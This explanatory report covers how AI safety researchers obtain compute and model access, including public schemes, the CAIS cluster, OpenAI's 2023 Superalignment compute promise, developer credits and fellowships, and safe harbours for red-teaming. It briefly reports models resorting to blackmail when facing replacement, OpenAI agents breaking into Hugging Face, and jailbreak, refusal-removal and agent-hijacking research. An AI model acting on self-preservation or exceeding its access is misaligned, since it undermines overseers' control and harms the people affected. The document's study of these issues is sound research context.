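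The AI Security Institute doesn't have to compete for time on the AI Research Resource on the same terms as other researchers. The government promised it priority access when founding it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The institute studies advanced models, including some that developers haven't yet released, and needs chips for its own experiments. Public guidance on the AI Research Resource doesn't give the number of hours the institute uses. The open call's terms allow the government to pause other projects for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements", but don't name the institute. The government could therefore pause an outside researcher's project for its own safety work or for something unrelated.

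### The Alignment Project

The institute also funds other people's safety research through its Alignment Project, which supports work on getting AI systems to act as their makers intend. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund stood at £27 million in February 2026, when it made its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. A second round was due that summer. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, as Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports.

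Grantees can get computing time and advice from the institute's scientists as well as money. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Amazon Web Services among the backers. Amazon donates cloud credits, so a team that needs chips can save its cash for salaries. Having both money and computing time matters because a group can't do much with half a million free GPU-hours if it has nobody to run the experiments. Applicants to the open call have to find money for salaries elsewhere.

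It is unclear how much of the fund will go to computing time. The research covers economics, game theory, cryptography and computational complexity theory, and much of it requires little or no computing. Theorists therefore need the grant money more than computing time. For researchers who want to retrain large models, even £1 million leaves little for computing after it has covered several salaries.

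OpenAI and Anthropic both support the fund, so grantees may end up criticising the products of companies that helped pay them. According to Business Today, OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and said its money would not influence how the fund selects projects. That is easier to believe because the institute runs the selection. But the people who choose the projects know that donors who dislike the results can decline to give again.

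### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, reserves its whole cluster for safety research. The cluster has always been much smaller than the public schemes, and it appears to have shrunk. In September 2025 CAIS gave its size as 256 A100 chips, but its *Compute Cluster* page now gives 80. *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* still describes the larger version, with 32 machines of eight chips each in Oracle's cloud. If CAIS rents these machines, as the arrangement suggests, it depends on the same market as the researchers it helps.

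The CAIS cluster's 80 chips, running all year, supply about 700,000 GPU-hours. The largest award in the UK open call is twice that, on newer and faster chips. However, only safety researchers can use the CAIS cluster, while neither public scheme guarantees them a share.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) accepted new outside applicants only if they already had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, according to the same September 2025 copy of its page. A 2025 copy of its *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* form was stricter, stating that CAIS was not accepting applications and that limited capacity made the form "primarily for professors". Relying on Schmidt Sciences' grant decisions saves CAIS the work of judging proposals from strangers, but a researcher whom Schmidt Sciences rejects gets neither the grant nor access to the cluster. Schmidt Sciences also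 backs the Alignment Project, so its opinion of a research direction has a lot of influence in a small field.

People with access may use the cluster only for projects that CAIS has approved in advance. The charity excludes work that improves a model's general capabilities, such as its reasoning or its accuracy on typical tasks. It also excludes work that makes a model safer only by making it more capable, such as improving its reasoning so that it might make fewer dangerous mistakes. Some work is harder to classify. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could count as safety, better performance, or both.

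In practice, CAIS seems to have interpreted "safety" fairly broadly. Zou and colleagues used the cluster for a 2023 study that used open models to find text that broke the safeguards of closed ones. Another team used it in work that removed nearly all refusals from Meta's Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars. The cluster also supported a paper on detecting malicious Android apps.

An approved project has no limit on the chips or hours it can use. Software called Slurm, which many research clusters run, puts the jobs in a queue, and CAIS relies on three rules to keep it moving:

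- A job may run for at most 48 hours. The researcher has to save her progress and submit the next stretch as a new job. Eight chips for two weeks would take at least seven jobs in a row, each of which may have to wait.
- Jobs that need many chips get lower priority. A job that needs 64 of 80 chips can't start until that many are free at once, and the chips set aside for it stand idle in the meantime. Small jobs fit into the gaps.
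- Staff can make exceptions. They can schedule a longer run or move a stuck job up the queue when a researcher asks.

The queue is longest before the deadlines of the big machine-learning conferences, when CAIS warns that researchers may be unable to reserve any chips. The arrangement works well for researchers who run many short experiments over several months, but badly for those who need to finish one large training run by a fixed date. In return for computing time, users acknowledge the cluster in their papers and let CAIS feature their work on its website.

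### The National Deep Inference Fabric

A large model takes up many chips even when nobody is using it. Kimi K2 needs two eight-chip machines, and a researcher who rents them also pays for the hours when she isn't running anything. The NSF-funded National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) avoids this waste by keeping open models loaded on shared machines.

Researchers use the models through NNsight, a free software library that *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) introduces together with the service. A user writes a short program on her own computer specifying which activations to read or change while the model runs. NNsight sends the program to the server, which runs it on the copy of the model already loaded there and returns the results. In Bucknall and Trager's terms, she can inspect and modify the model, which a commercial API doesn't normally allow. Many people can share one loaded copy because each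 uses it only briefly.

Antypas presented NDIF as a way to probe and alter models with a trillion parameters, or weights. NDIF can't offer closed models because it doesn't have their weights, but this matters less than it once did. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on computer-security tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

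NDIF also shows that outsiders can experiment on a network's internals without receiving a copy of the weights. The developer of a closed model could run a similar service on its own servers, but it would have to limit how many activations each user could download so that no one could reconstruct the weights. Open models don't need this precaution.

### Themes, reviewers, lotteries and queues

The theme of a call matters more than any later step because it determines which projects compete with each other. A study of deceptive models competes with other safety projects on the CAIS cluster, but in the UK open call it would compete with fusion and drug research under criteria written for those fields. However, a theme protects safety research only if the organisers stick to it. NAIRR's first call was about trustworthy AI, but the organisers also accepted permafrost mapping.

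Most schemes then use peer review to choose among the proposals. There is little evidence on how well this works for computing time, but there is a lot from astronomy, where telescope time is also scarce, free to its users and shared out in hours. Some observatories have compared ways of allocating it.

Traditionally, a panel of experts reads the proposals, meets and agrees on a ranking. As the number of proposals grows, panels become expensive and reviewers hard to find. In *Telescope Time Without Tears*, Merrifield and Saari (2009) suggested that applicants review one another's proposals instead. Each applicant would rank a handful of rival proposals, and the organisers would combine the rankings. This method, called distributed peer review, also discourages people from applying when they have little chance of success, because everyone who applies has to read other proposals.

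The UK has switched from expert review to review by other applicants. Independent experts judged applications to its earlier call for large awards, the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025). In the 2026 open call, each applicant reviewed up to five other proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline forfeited their own proposal. The organisers sorted applicants into separate pools so that nobody could improve their chances by marking down a rival.

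The astronomers' results suggest that such a switch does little harm. ALMA, a large radio observatory in Chile, changed to distributed review in 2021. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compared over 20,000 proposals from before and after the change, and found that the new system largely reproduced the old one's patterns of who ranked well. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment at the European Southern Observatory that found the two methods statistically the same. ALMA's change wasn't a controlled experiment, since the observatory began to hide applicants' names from reviewers at about the same time. A bigger limitation is that both studies compare one set of rankings with another, and don't test whether either method picks the projects that go on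 to discover the most.

Distributed review may work less well for safety proposals. Applicants review each other's proposals, so if few safety researchers apply to a science call, people from other fields will judge their work. ALMA matches proposals to reviewers by expertise, but that helps only if some of the applicants know the field.

Reviewers also disagree a great deal. Carpenter and Corvillón found that individual rankings of the same proposal varied widely under both systems, and that panel discussion reduced the spread only partly. ALMA gets ten reviews for each proposal. In the UK call each applicant wrote at most five, so proposals received at most five on average. To see why this matters, suppose that reviewers score proposals out of ten and that their scores for the same proposal typically scatter by 2 points around its true merit. (These figures are invented.) The average of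 *n* reviews then has a typical error of 2/√*n*:

- with 10 reviews, 2/√10 = 0.63 points
- with 5 reviews, 2/√5 = 0.89 points

If two proposals have average review scores of 7.0 and 6.5, and nothing else is known about them, the probability that the lower-scoring one is actually better is about 29% with ten reviews each and 35% with five.

Numbers like these make it more reasonable to allocate some computing by lottery. In the UK call, officials sort proposals into three tiers after review. They allocate hours to the top tier first, then can use partial randomisation to distribute the remaining hours within the middle tier until the budget runs out. A separate UK government scheme, the *Cloud access call* (2026), offered about 20 small companies up to £400,000 each in cloud credits. If too many companies applied, officials would filter them by national benefit and ability to deliver the project,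 then hold a ballot.

It makes sense to randomise only among the middle-ranked proposals. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (Mason et al., 2014) reports a trial of distributed review at another observatory, in which the applicants and the usual committee agreed on the weakest proposals. That fits the common view among astronomers that the best and worst proposals are easy to spot. The trial is weak evidence about the best ones, because the teams that the committee rated highest didn't take part.

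A lottery still discards useful information, since in the example with five reviews the higher-scored proposal is the better one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The stronger argument for lotteries is that reviewers may share a bias. At ALMA, applicants from Europe and North America ranked above average under both systems, and it's impossible to tell from the data whether their proposals were better or reviewers favoured them. Averaging more reviews doesn't remove a preference that most reviewers hold, but a draw isn't affected by it. Safety researchers with an unfashionable idea might do better in a draw than with five sceptical reviewers, provided their proposal reaches the middle tier first.

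Using a queue removes the need for most of this judging. NAIRR's first call combined review with first-come, first-served allocation, which favors people who hear about a call early and have a proposal ready. On the CAIS cluster, the queue determines only when approved researchers get their chips. Neither queue puts more important projects first, which is presumably why CAIS lets its staff override the software.

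CAIS also judges projects after they have begun. Researchers request access for one or two four-month periods, report on their progress in February, June or October, and reapply if they need longer. Staff then consider what the team has produced on the cluster as well as what it proposes to do next. This gives them better evidence than a proposal alone, and stalled projects lose their chips within months. New groups have no results to show, which CAIS partly addresses by giving people in training programmes and other early-career researchers limited access to a few of its machines.

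## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power to safety

Safety researchers who work for a developer ask their own managers for chips, and the managers can say no, but the researchers don't have to compete with fusion projects for time on a public supercomputer. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a share of its compute to one kind of safety research. Less than a year later it had dissolved the team at the centre of the promise, and people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received anything close to that share.

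### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years by building an automated researcher about as good at alignment research as a person, then running it on a vast scale. This would take far more chips than a small team's ordinary experiments.

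OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that Leike called this "not a small amount" on Twitter.

The words "to date" limit the promise to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. In the announcement, OpenAI also said it expected many teams to contribute, so the new team had no exclusive right to the 20%. However, OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models, so a better content filter for ChatGPT, for example, shouldn't count towards the 20%.

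Readers could easily miss how limited the promise was. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". This leaves out "to date", so it sounds like a share of everything OpenAI would acquire by 2027.

### A fifth of which total?

For a fast-growing company, the difference is enormous. As an illustration, call the compute that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 one unit, and suppose that the company uses 1, 3, 9 and 27 units over the next four years. (The growth rate is invented.) Total use is then 40 units. A fifth of the original unit is 0.2, and

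0.2 / 40 = 0.5%.

A source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn's (2024) investigation for Fortune, said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the compute in the fourth year. The table shows the illustration under the first two possibilities and under the more generous reading that the press coverage suggested.

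| What the promise might mean | Units over four years | Share of first year's use | Share of fourth year's use | Share of all four years' use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the mid-2023 amount each year | 0.2 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 20% of the mid-2023 amount each year | 0.8 | 20% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI uses each year | 8 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The published wording fits the top and middle rows, but not the bottom one. If "compute" means a quantity of chip time, OpenAI could use a fifth of it once, as in the top row. If it means a set of chips, a fifth of them could run year after year, as in the middle row.

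Leaving most of the compute until the fourth year would have suited the research plan, because the automated researcher would come last and need the most chips. It would also have prevented anyone from proving before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

### Refused requests and resignations

OpenAI sets its compute budgets every quarter. Between budgets, researchers can ask for extra capacity, called "flex" compute internally. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team received far less than the promised share in the regular budgets and that senior managers routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but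 one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work. Kahn's sources said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five of them said its problems got worse after that, while another said they had existed from the start. Both accounts can be true, but if the problems existed from the start, it is harder to blame the shortage on a personal feud.

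Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI was folding the team into its wider research. OpenAI reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and may have shared the team's grievances, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. The claim that the team never got close to 20% of the mid-2023 compute is weaker evidence of a broken promise than it sounds, because the team lasted only a little over ten months of the promised four years. At an even pace, it would have received about 4% of the mid-2023 amount by then. The rejected requests are stronger evidence, because OpenAI refused them when the team had received far less than the promised total.

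In 2026, a New Yorker investigation found that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary. In the illustration, that would be at most 0.02 units in the first year, a tenth of the smallest amount OpenAI could have meant. But if OpenAI had kept giving alignment 1% to 2% of its growing compute for all four years, the total would have been 0.4 to 0.8 units, more than enough to keep the narrowest version of the promise.

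### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike on X. They thanked him, said that OpenAI had to keep "elevating" its safety work, and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Kahn quotes nothing from their reply about how much compute the team received.

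The company defended the reorganisation as a way to avoid keeping safety researchers "cloistered", as Holmes puts it in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Alignment researchers who work alongside the people training a model can learn about problems earlier and may have more influence over what happens next. But it is harder to tell how much compute goes to alignment when no team has a budget for it. By August, nearly half of the staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

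That summer Altman said that OpenAI still intended to devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. He presented this as reaffirming the existing promise, but the new one was much larger. A fifth of OpenAI's computing resources, if that includes later purchases, would be 8 units in the illustration instead of 0.2. However, OpenAI could meet some of the new promise with work it would have done anyway, because "safety measures" could include filters and tests for current products. The 2023 announcement had treated those as separate work.

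### Why nobody could enforce it

OpenAI made its promise in a public blog post. The Superalignment team had no contract guaranteeing it a set number of GPU-hours, and no outside funder could withhold money if OpenAI didn't provide the compute. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, OpenAI kept the entitlement to all its compute and could refuse its own researchers as freely as outsiders.

The team also had to compete for chips with products such as ChatGPT and with other researchers. A chip that serves ChatGPT users earns money immediately, while an alignment experiment may be useful only years later, and other companies may get much of the benefit because OpenAI planned to share the results widely. In a 2026 account of its research, OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for progress and says this constraint may become more important.

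The team also couldn't safely tell the public about the shortfall. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their vested equity (company shares they had already earned). OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that allowed it to take back this equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and OpenAI had never used it. The Decoder reports that the company removed it in May 2024. That made it easier for former employees to speak, but current employees presumably still have to keep budgets confidential.

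Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, also didn't establish how many chips the Superalignment team received. Musk, one of OpenAI's co-founders, claimed that the company had violated its charitable mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

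### What OpenAI discloses now

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a new system for monitoring its riskiest work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI says it won't pass the cost on to customers. TechSpot describes the figure as roughly 20% of the monitored models' inference compute (the compute used to run a model after training).

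This monitoring figure is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20%, but it shows how easily a company could meet a broad safety target. If the monitored models use 100 units of compute and the monitors use 20, monitoring takes up 20/120, or about 17%, of the total. A company that monitored all its computing this way would be most of the way to "at least 20%" for safety before it ran any alignment experiments. Monitoring has one advantage over the 2023 promise, because its compute grows automatically as the company runs its models more.

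OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. OpenAI explained that it wanted time to strengthen its safeguards. It put its largest planned training run on hold as well, and meanwhile ran smaller jobs to test those safeguards. This is good evidence that OpenAI will delay valuable work when it sees an immediate danger. It is much weaker evidence that the company protects long-term research, which was the purpose of the 2023 promise. In September, with ten months of the original four years left, the company acknowledged that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, Fortune (2026) reports. (Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems.)

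The same disclosure reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of compute a day to run AI agents. At that rate, one person would spend the smallest typical Foresight Institute grant, $30,000, within 50 days. OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. A company that measures its research this closely could probably estimate the share of its compute that goes to safety, but outsiders can't work it out from these figures. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November. The first assessments under those agreements focus on alignment and safeguards instead of budgets.

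### Proposals for a fixed share

In May 2024, the month the Superalignment team ended, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Their article in *Science*, "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress", estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

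Unlike OpenAI's promise, a share of the research budget would grow with the company and cover salaries as well as chips. It would also give safety teams some protection from having to bargain for resources every quarter, if someone enforced it. If the same rule applied to every developer, none would fall behind its competitors by spending money on safety.

It is hard to decide what counts as safety work. Before 2023, OpenAI's alignment researchers worked on training models with human feedback, AIwire notes. That can make a model less harmful, but it also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use and easier to sell. They also worked on training AI systems to do alignment research, and such a system may be able to speed up other AI research too. A developer could label much of its ordinary work as safety without lying. Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least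 safety-adjacent projects", a description broad enough to include such work.

A stricter definition would help, such as the Center for AI Safety's rule against projects that make a model safer only by making it more capable. But the center applies that rule to other people's projects, while a developer judging its own work against a quota would have a strong reason to be lenient. An outsider would have to check what the developer counted as safety work.

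Even if a company honestly meets its quota, the quota measures only how much computing power it uses for safety. A team can use up its allocation on repetitive experiments, while some useful theory needs almost no computing. The right share also depends on the developer, since a company that makes small translation models probably has less reason to devote a third of its budget to safety than one trying to build superintelligence. Managers might also treat the minimum as a maximum and refuse a valuable project because the safety team had already used its share.

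These objections are stronger against imposing one percentage on every developer than against asking developers for clear commitments. OpenAI could have promised a minimum number of GPU-hours for each year, named the kinds of project that qualified and let an outside auditor check the records. Outsiders would then have known by July 2024 whether OpenAI had provided the first year's compute, though this wouldn't have guaranteed good research.

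## Free credits, fellowships and early access from AI developers

AI developers also give outside safety researchers some free access. Most recipients get a small credit towards API queries. A few get fellowships with a stipend and a computing budget, and developers occasionally let outsiders try a model before its release. The developer chooses the recipients, and it has a much bigger stake in their findings than a supercomputing centre does.

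### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer

OpenAI reopened its Researcher Access Program in February 2025, and Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) gives the rules for a similar program. Both companies also run fellowships. OpenAI (2026) announced its first fellowship, a pilot, in April, and Anthropic has taken on more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

| | Who can apply | What they get | When the company decides | Main conditions |
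|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI credits | Researchers in countries where OpenAI offers its API, especially early-career or poorly funded ones | Up to $1,000, valid for 12 months | Every three months | Public models only; ordinary usage policies |
| Anthropic credits | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | $1,000, rarely more | Monthly | Standard models only; ordinary usage policy |
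| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Researchers, engineers and practitioners from a range of fields | Stipend, API credits and a mentor, September 2026 to February 2027 | By July 25, 2026 | A paper, benchmark or similar by the end; no access to internal systems |
| Anthropic Fellows | People who can program well, with or without a PhD | $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for computing, and a mentor, for four months | Several times a year | Full-time work on a project that a mentor proposes |

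Google seems to support safety researchers more through mentoring and placements than through credits. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that Google DeepMind supplied many mentors to MATS, an independent training programme for safety researchers, but listed no credits or grants from the company. Google also takes students and fellows onto its research teams for several months, and some of them work on safety, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*.

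A $1,000 grant covers a sixth of the $6,000 agent evaluation priced earlier. The evaluation has 500 tasks that cost $12 each on Claude Opus 5.5, so the grant pays for 83 of them, though caching might raise that to about 190. A short question with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs only 1.4 cents, so the same grant pays for about 71,000 of those. That is plenty for a student who wants to measure how often a chatbot flatters its users.

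Credits can also take a while to arrive. An applicant who just misses OpenAI's March review has to wait until the June one, then another four to six weeks for the credits, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*. Anthropic makes decisions monthly but only notifies successful applicants. It suggests that anyone who needs credits sooner buy them in the meantime.

The fellowships are worth far more. At Anthropic's advertised weekly rate, four months' stipend comes to about $65,000, and the computing budget adds $60,000, enough to run the agent evaluation ten times. But applicants must have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Launch Your AI Career with the Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). They also go through a reference check, technical tests and interviews. Some places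 may have little to do with safety, since USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning for the January 2027 intake.

Fellows give up some independence in return. Anthropic's mentors pitch ideas, and each fellow picks one and shapes it with the mentor. Fellows typically have no authority over product releases. Campus Technology notes that OpenAI did not explain how it would use its fellows' findings in product decisions.

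### Early access, and one outsider with an employee's access

In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply to test its next frontier models before release. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* suggested that researchers design new evaluations or build controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model could cause serious harm. Unlike credits, early access gave them a chance to find problems before customers had the model. OpenAI described the programme as a complement to its formal testing. Applications closed on January 10, 2025.

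OpenAI also keeps a network of vetted outside testers and commissions them as needed. Some contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Anthropic gives only "a very limited number" of testing partners, whom it doesn't admit through the credit scheme, access to its unreleased models.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is the exception, because Anthropic gave him employee-level access. His case shows that a developer can trust an outsider with nearly everything its own staff can use. Other researchers can't get the same access through the public scheme, which excludes non-public models.

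Knowing someone at the company also helps with smaller requests, such as exemptions from the usage policy. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption on her behalf. This is a sensible security measure because the employee can vouch for her, but a stranger with an equally good project doesn't have this option.

### Ordinary rules and closed accounts

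Credit recipients get the same product as paying customers. OpenAI invites proposals on how its models work "mechanistically" and what concepts they use, but the credits pay only for queries to public models, which don't give access to the models' internals. Anthropic's scheme doesn't include fine-tuning. Anthropic lets researchers use retired models in special cases, which helps them repeat old experiments, but they have to apply separately and pay the standard price.

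The usage rules are a bigger problem for red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses. Anthropic takes action when the share of an organisation's prompts that break its policy passes a threshold, and it makes no exception for credit recipients. A red-teamer may break the policy with nearly every prompt. Anthropic also advises research groups to share one account. Other members' prompts then lower the red-teamer's share of the total, but if the account still passes the threshold, the whole group could lose access. OpenAI also applies its ordinary policies to researchers, and tells those who think they were suspended by mistake to appeal through its help centre.

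Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but described the case of one co-author, the artist Reid Southen. He found that the image generator Midjourney had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation.

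It's hard to tell from this how common suspensions are. Longpre and colleagues drew on informal conversations among people who already did such research, and found OpenAI's enforcement often lax. They note that they couldn't count the people who never started because they feared losing an account they needed for other work.

### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises to researchers who test released models in good faith. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which the developer agrees not to sue. Developers might otherwise have grounds to sue under two American laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers bypassing technical protections. The second is a technical safe harbour, under which the developer tries not to penalise accounts used for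 such research, offers a transparent appeal and restores any account it has wrongly closed.

Researchers would also have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and stop if they came across other people's private data. The developer could not alone decide whether someone had acted in good faith. Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal prosecution, which matters for image generators because producing some kinds of image is a crime in some places, whatever the purpose.

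OpenAI adopted part of this proposal before it was published. In April 2023 it promised not to sue people who tested its websites and servers under its rules. After reading an early draft by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended the promise to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. Its bounty rules of July 2024 also offered protection for what OpenAI called "model issues research". OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, as updated in November 2025, contains no safe harbour of its own and refers researchers to the bounty rules.

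Other developers had done less when the proposal appeared. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research and reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Firms that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support the researcher if someone else does. CyberScoop names no frontier developer among the adopters, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. Neither company answered CyberScoop's request for comment.

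### Security flaws and safety flaws

Most existing protection for testers dates from a time when they looked for ways to break into computers. A researcher who discovers that she can read another customer's files has found a security flaw, and most companies have a procedure for that. But if she discovers that a chatbot will explain how to make a poison when asked in a rarely used language, the model has produced text that the usage policy forbids without anyone breaking into anything, and she has probably broken the policy herself by asking. OpenAI's procedure for cataloguing vulnerabilities excludes such cases and sends them to separate channels.

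One of those channels is the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March. It accepts reports of, for example, hidden text that hijacks a customer's AI agent at least half the time. It also accepts reports of models that reveal proprietary information related to their reasoning. Some safety researchers want to study that reasoning, but OpenAI treats its exposure as a fault.

Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, are outside the public bounty's scope. OpenAI runs private contests for some of them, and participants in the one described in OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic sends jailbreak researchers to a bounty of its own. These contests are good for finding flaws that the company can then patch. They are less suitable for measuring how often a model misbehaves and publishing the result, because a bounty rewards finding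 individual flaws and a non-disclosure agreement may restrict what researchers can publish.

### How the companies compare

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation-supported study, examined six developers. It found that some of them subsidised API access, but few had adequate appeals processes and none shared information about how people used its models. Harrington and Vermeulen also complained that most developers made it hard to keep working with a fixed version of a model, a problem that Anthropic's arrangement for retired models now partly solves.

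The Future of Life Institute's 2025 indicator compared seven companies on their support for outside safety research. It found no mentoring or funding from Meta, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI or xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did offer mentoring but had not published the weights of their frontier models, whereas Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu had. Free weights are more useful than $1,000 of queries to researchers who study a network's internals, so which company helps most depends heavily on what the researcher needs.

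For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On existential safety, the weakest area across the industry, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+. The grades also cover areas such as governance and current harms, so they are only a rough guide to how a company treats outside researchers.

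The grades are based largely on public material and a survey of the companies. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and those four came last. They may have lost marks for things they do but don't publicise, or they may have had little to report.

### Whether developers pick their own critics

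Harrington and Vermeulen warned that developers could favour research that suits their priorities or threatens their business less. Anthropic openly does the first, giving credits only for topics it considers high priority. A charity with a theme could reasonably do the same, and the topics Anthropic names are real safety problems. The worry is that a company may not support research it would prefer nobody did.

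There is little direct evidence of such bias. Longpre and colleagues reported a "strong impression" among researchers that contacts at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes, but this could be because well-connected people often write better proposals, not because of favouritism. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's programme page gives an acceptance rate, and Anthropic doesn't explain its refusals. If it rejected every proposal to test its own safety claims, outsiders couldn't tell. Publishing the number of applications and awards on each topic would take little effort and would reveal such a pattern.

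Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship. For the first cohort the figure was over 80%, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, and the overall share may be lower just because recent fellows haven't finished writing. Anthropic doesn't suppress all unflattering results, since it advertises one such study to new applicants. In that study, fellows put 16 frontier models in simulated companies, and models from different developers resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals.

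However, a finding about the whole industry doesn't particularly harm Anthropic's position against its rivals. A tougher test would be a fellow's paper arguing that Anthropic had released a model in breach of its own safety rules. Over 35% of past fellows have gone on to work at Anthropic, and a fellow who hopes to join them has a good reason not to propose that paper, so it could go unwritten without anyone at the company refusing it.

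Developers keep control mainly to limit cost and misuse. Anthropic says it receives thousands of applications a month, sometimes thousands in a week, and that strict limits keep a free scheme sustainable. The credits are cheap for a company of its size. If it approved 3,000 applicants in a month, they would get $3 million of queries at list price, about a thousandth of what it is due to pay SpaceX each month for computing. It is probably harder to check that 3,000 applicants are who they claim to be, especially as a scheme that accepted everyone would soon attract many more.

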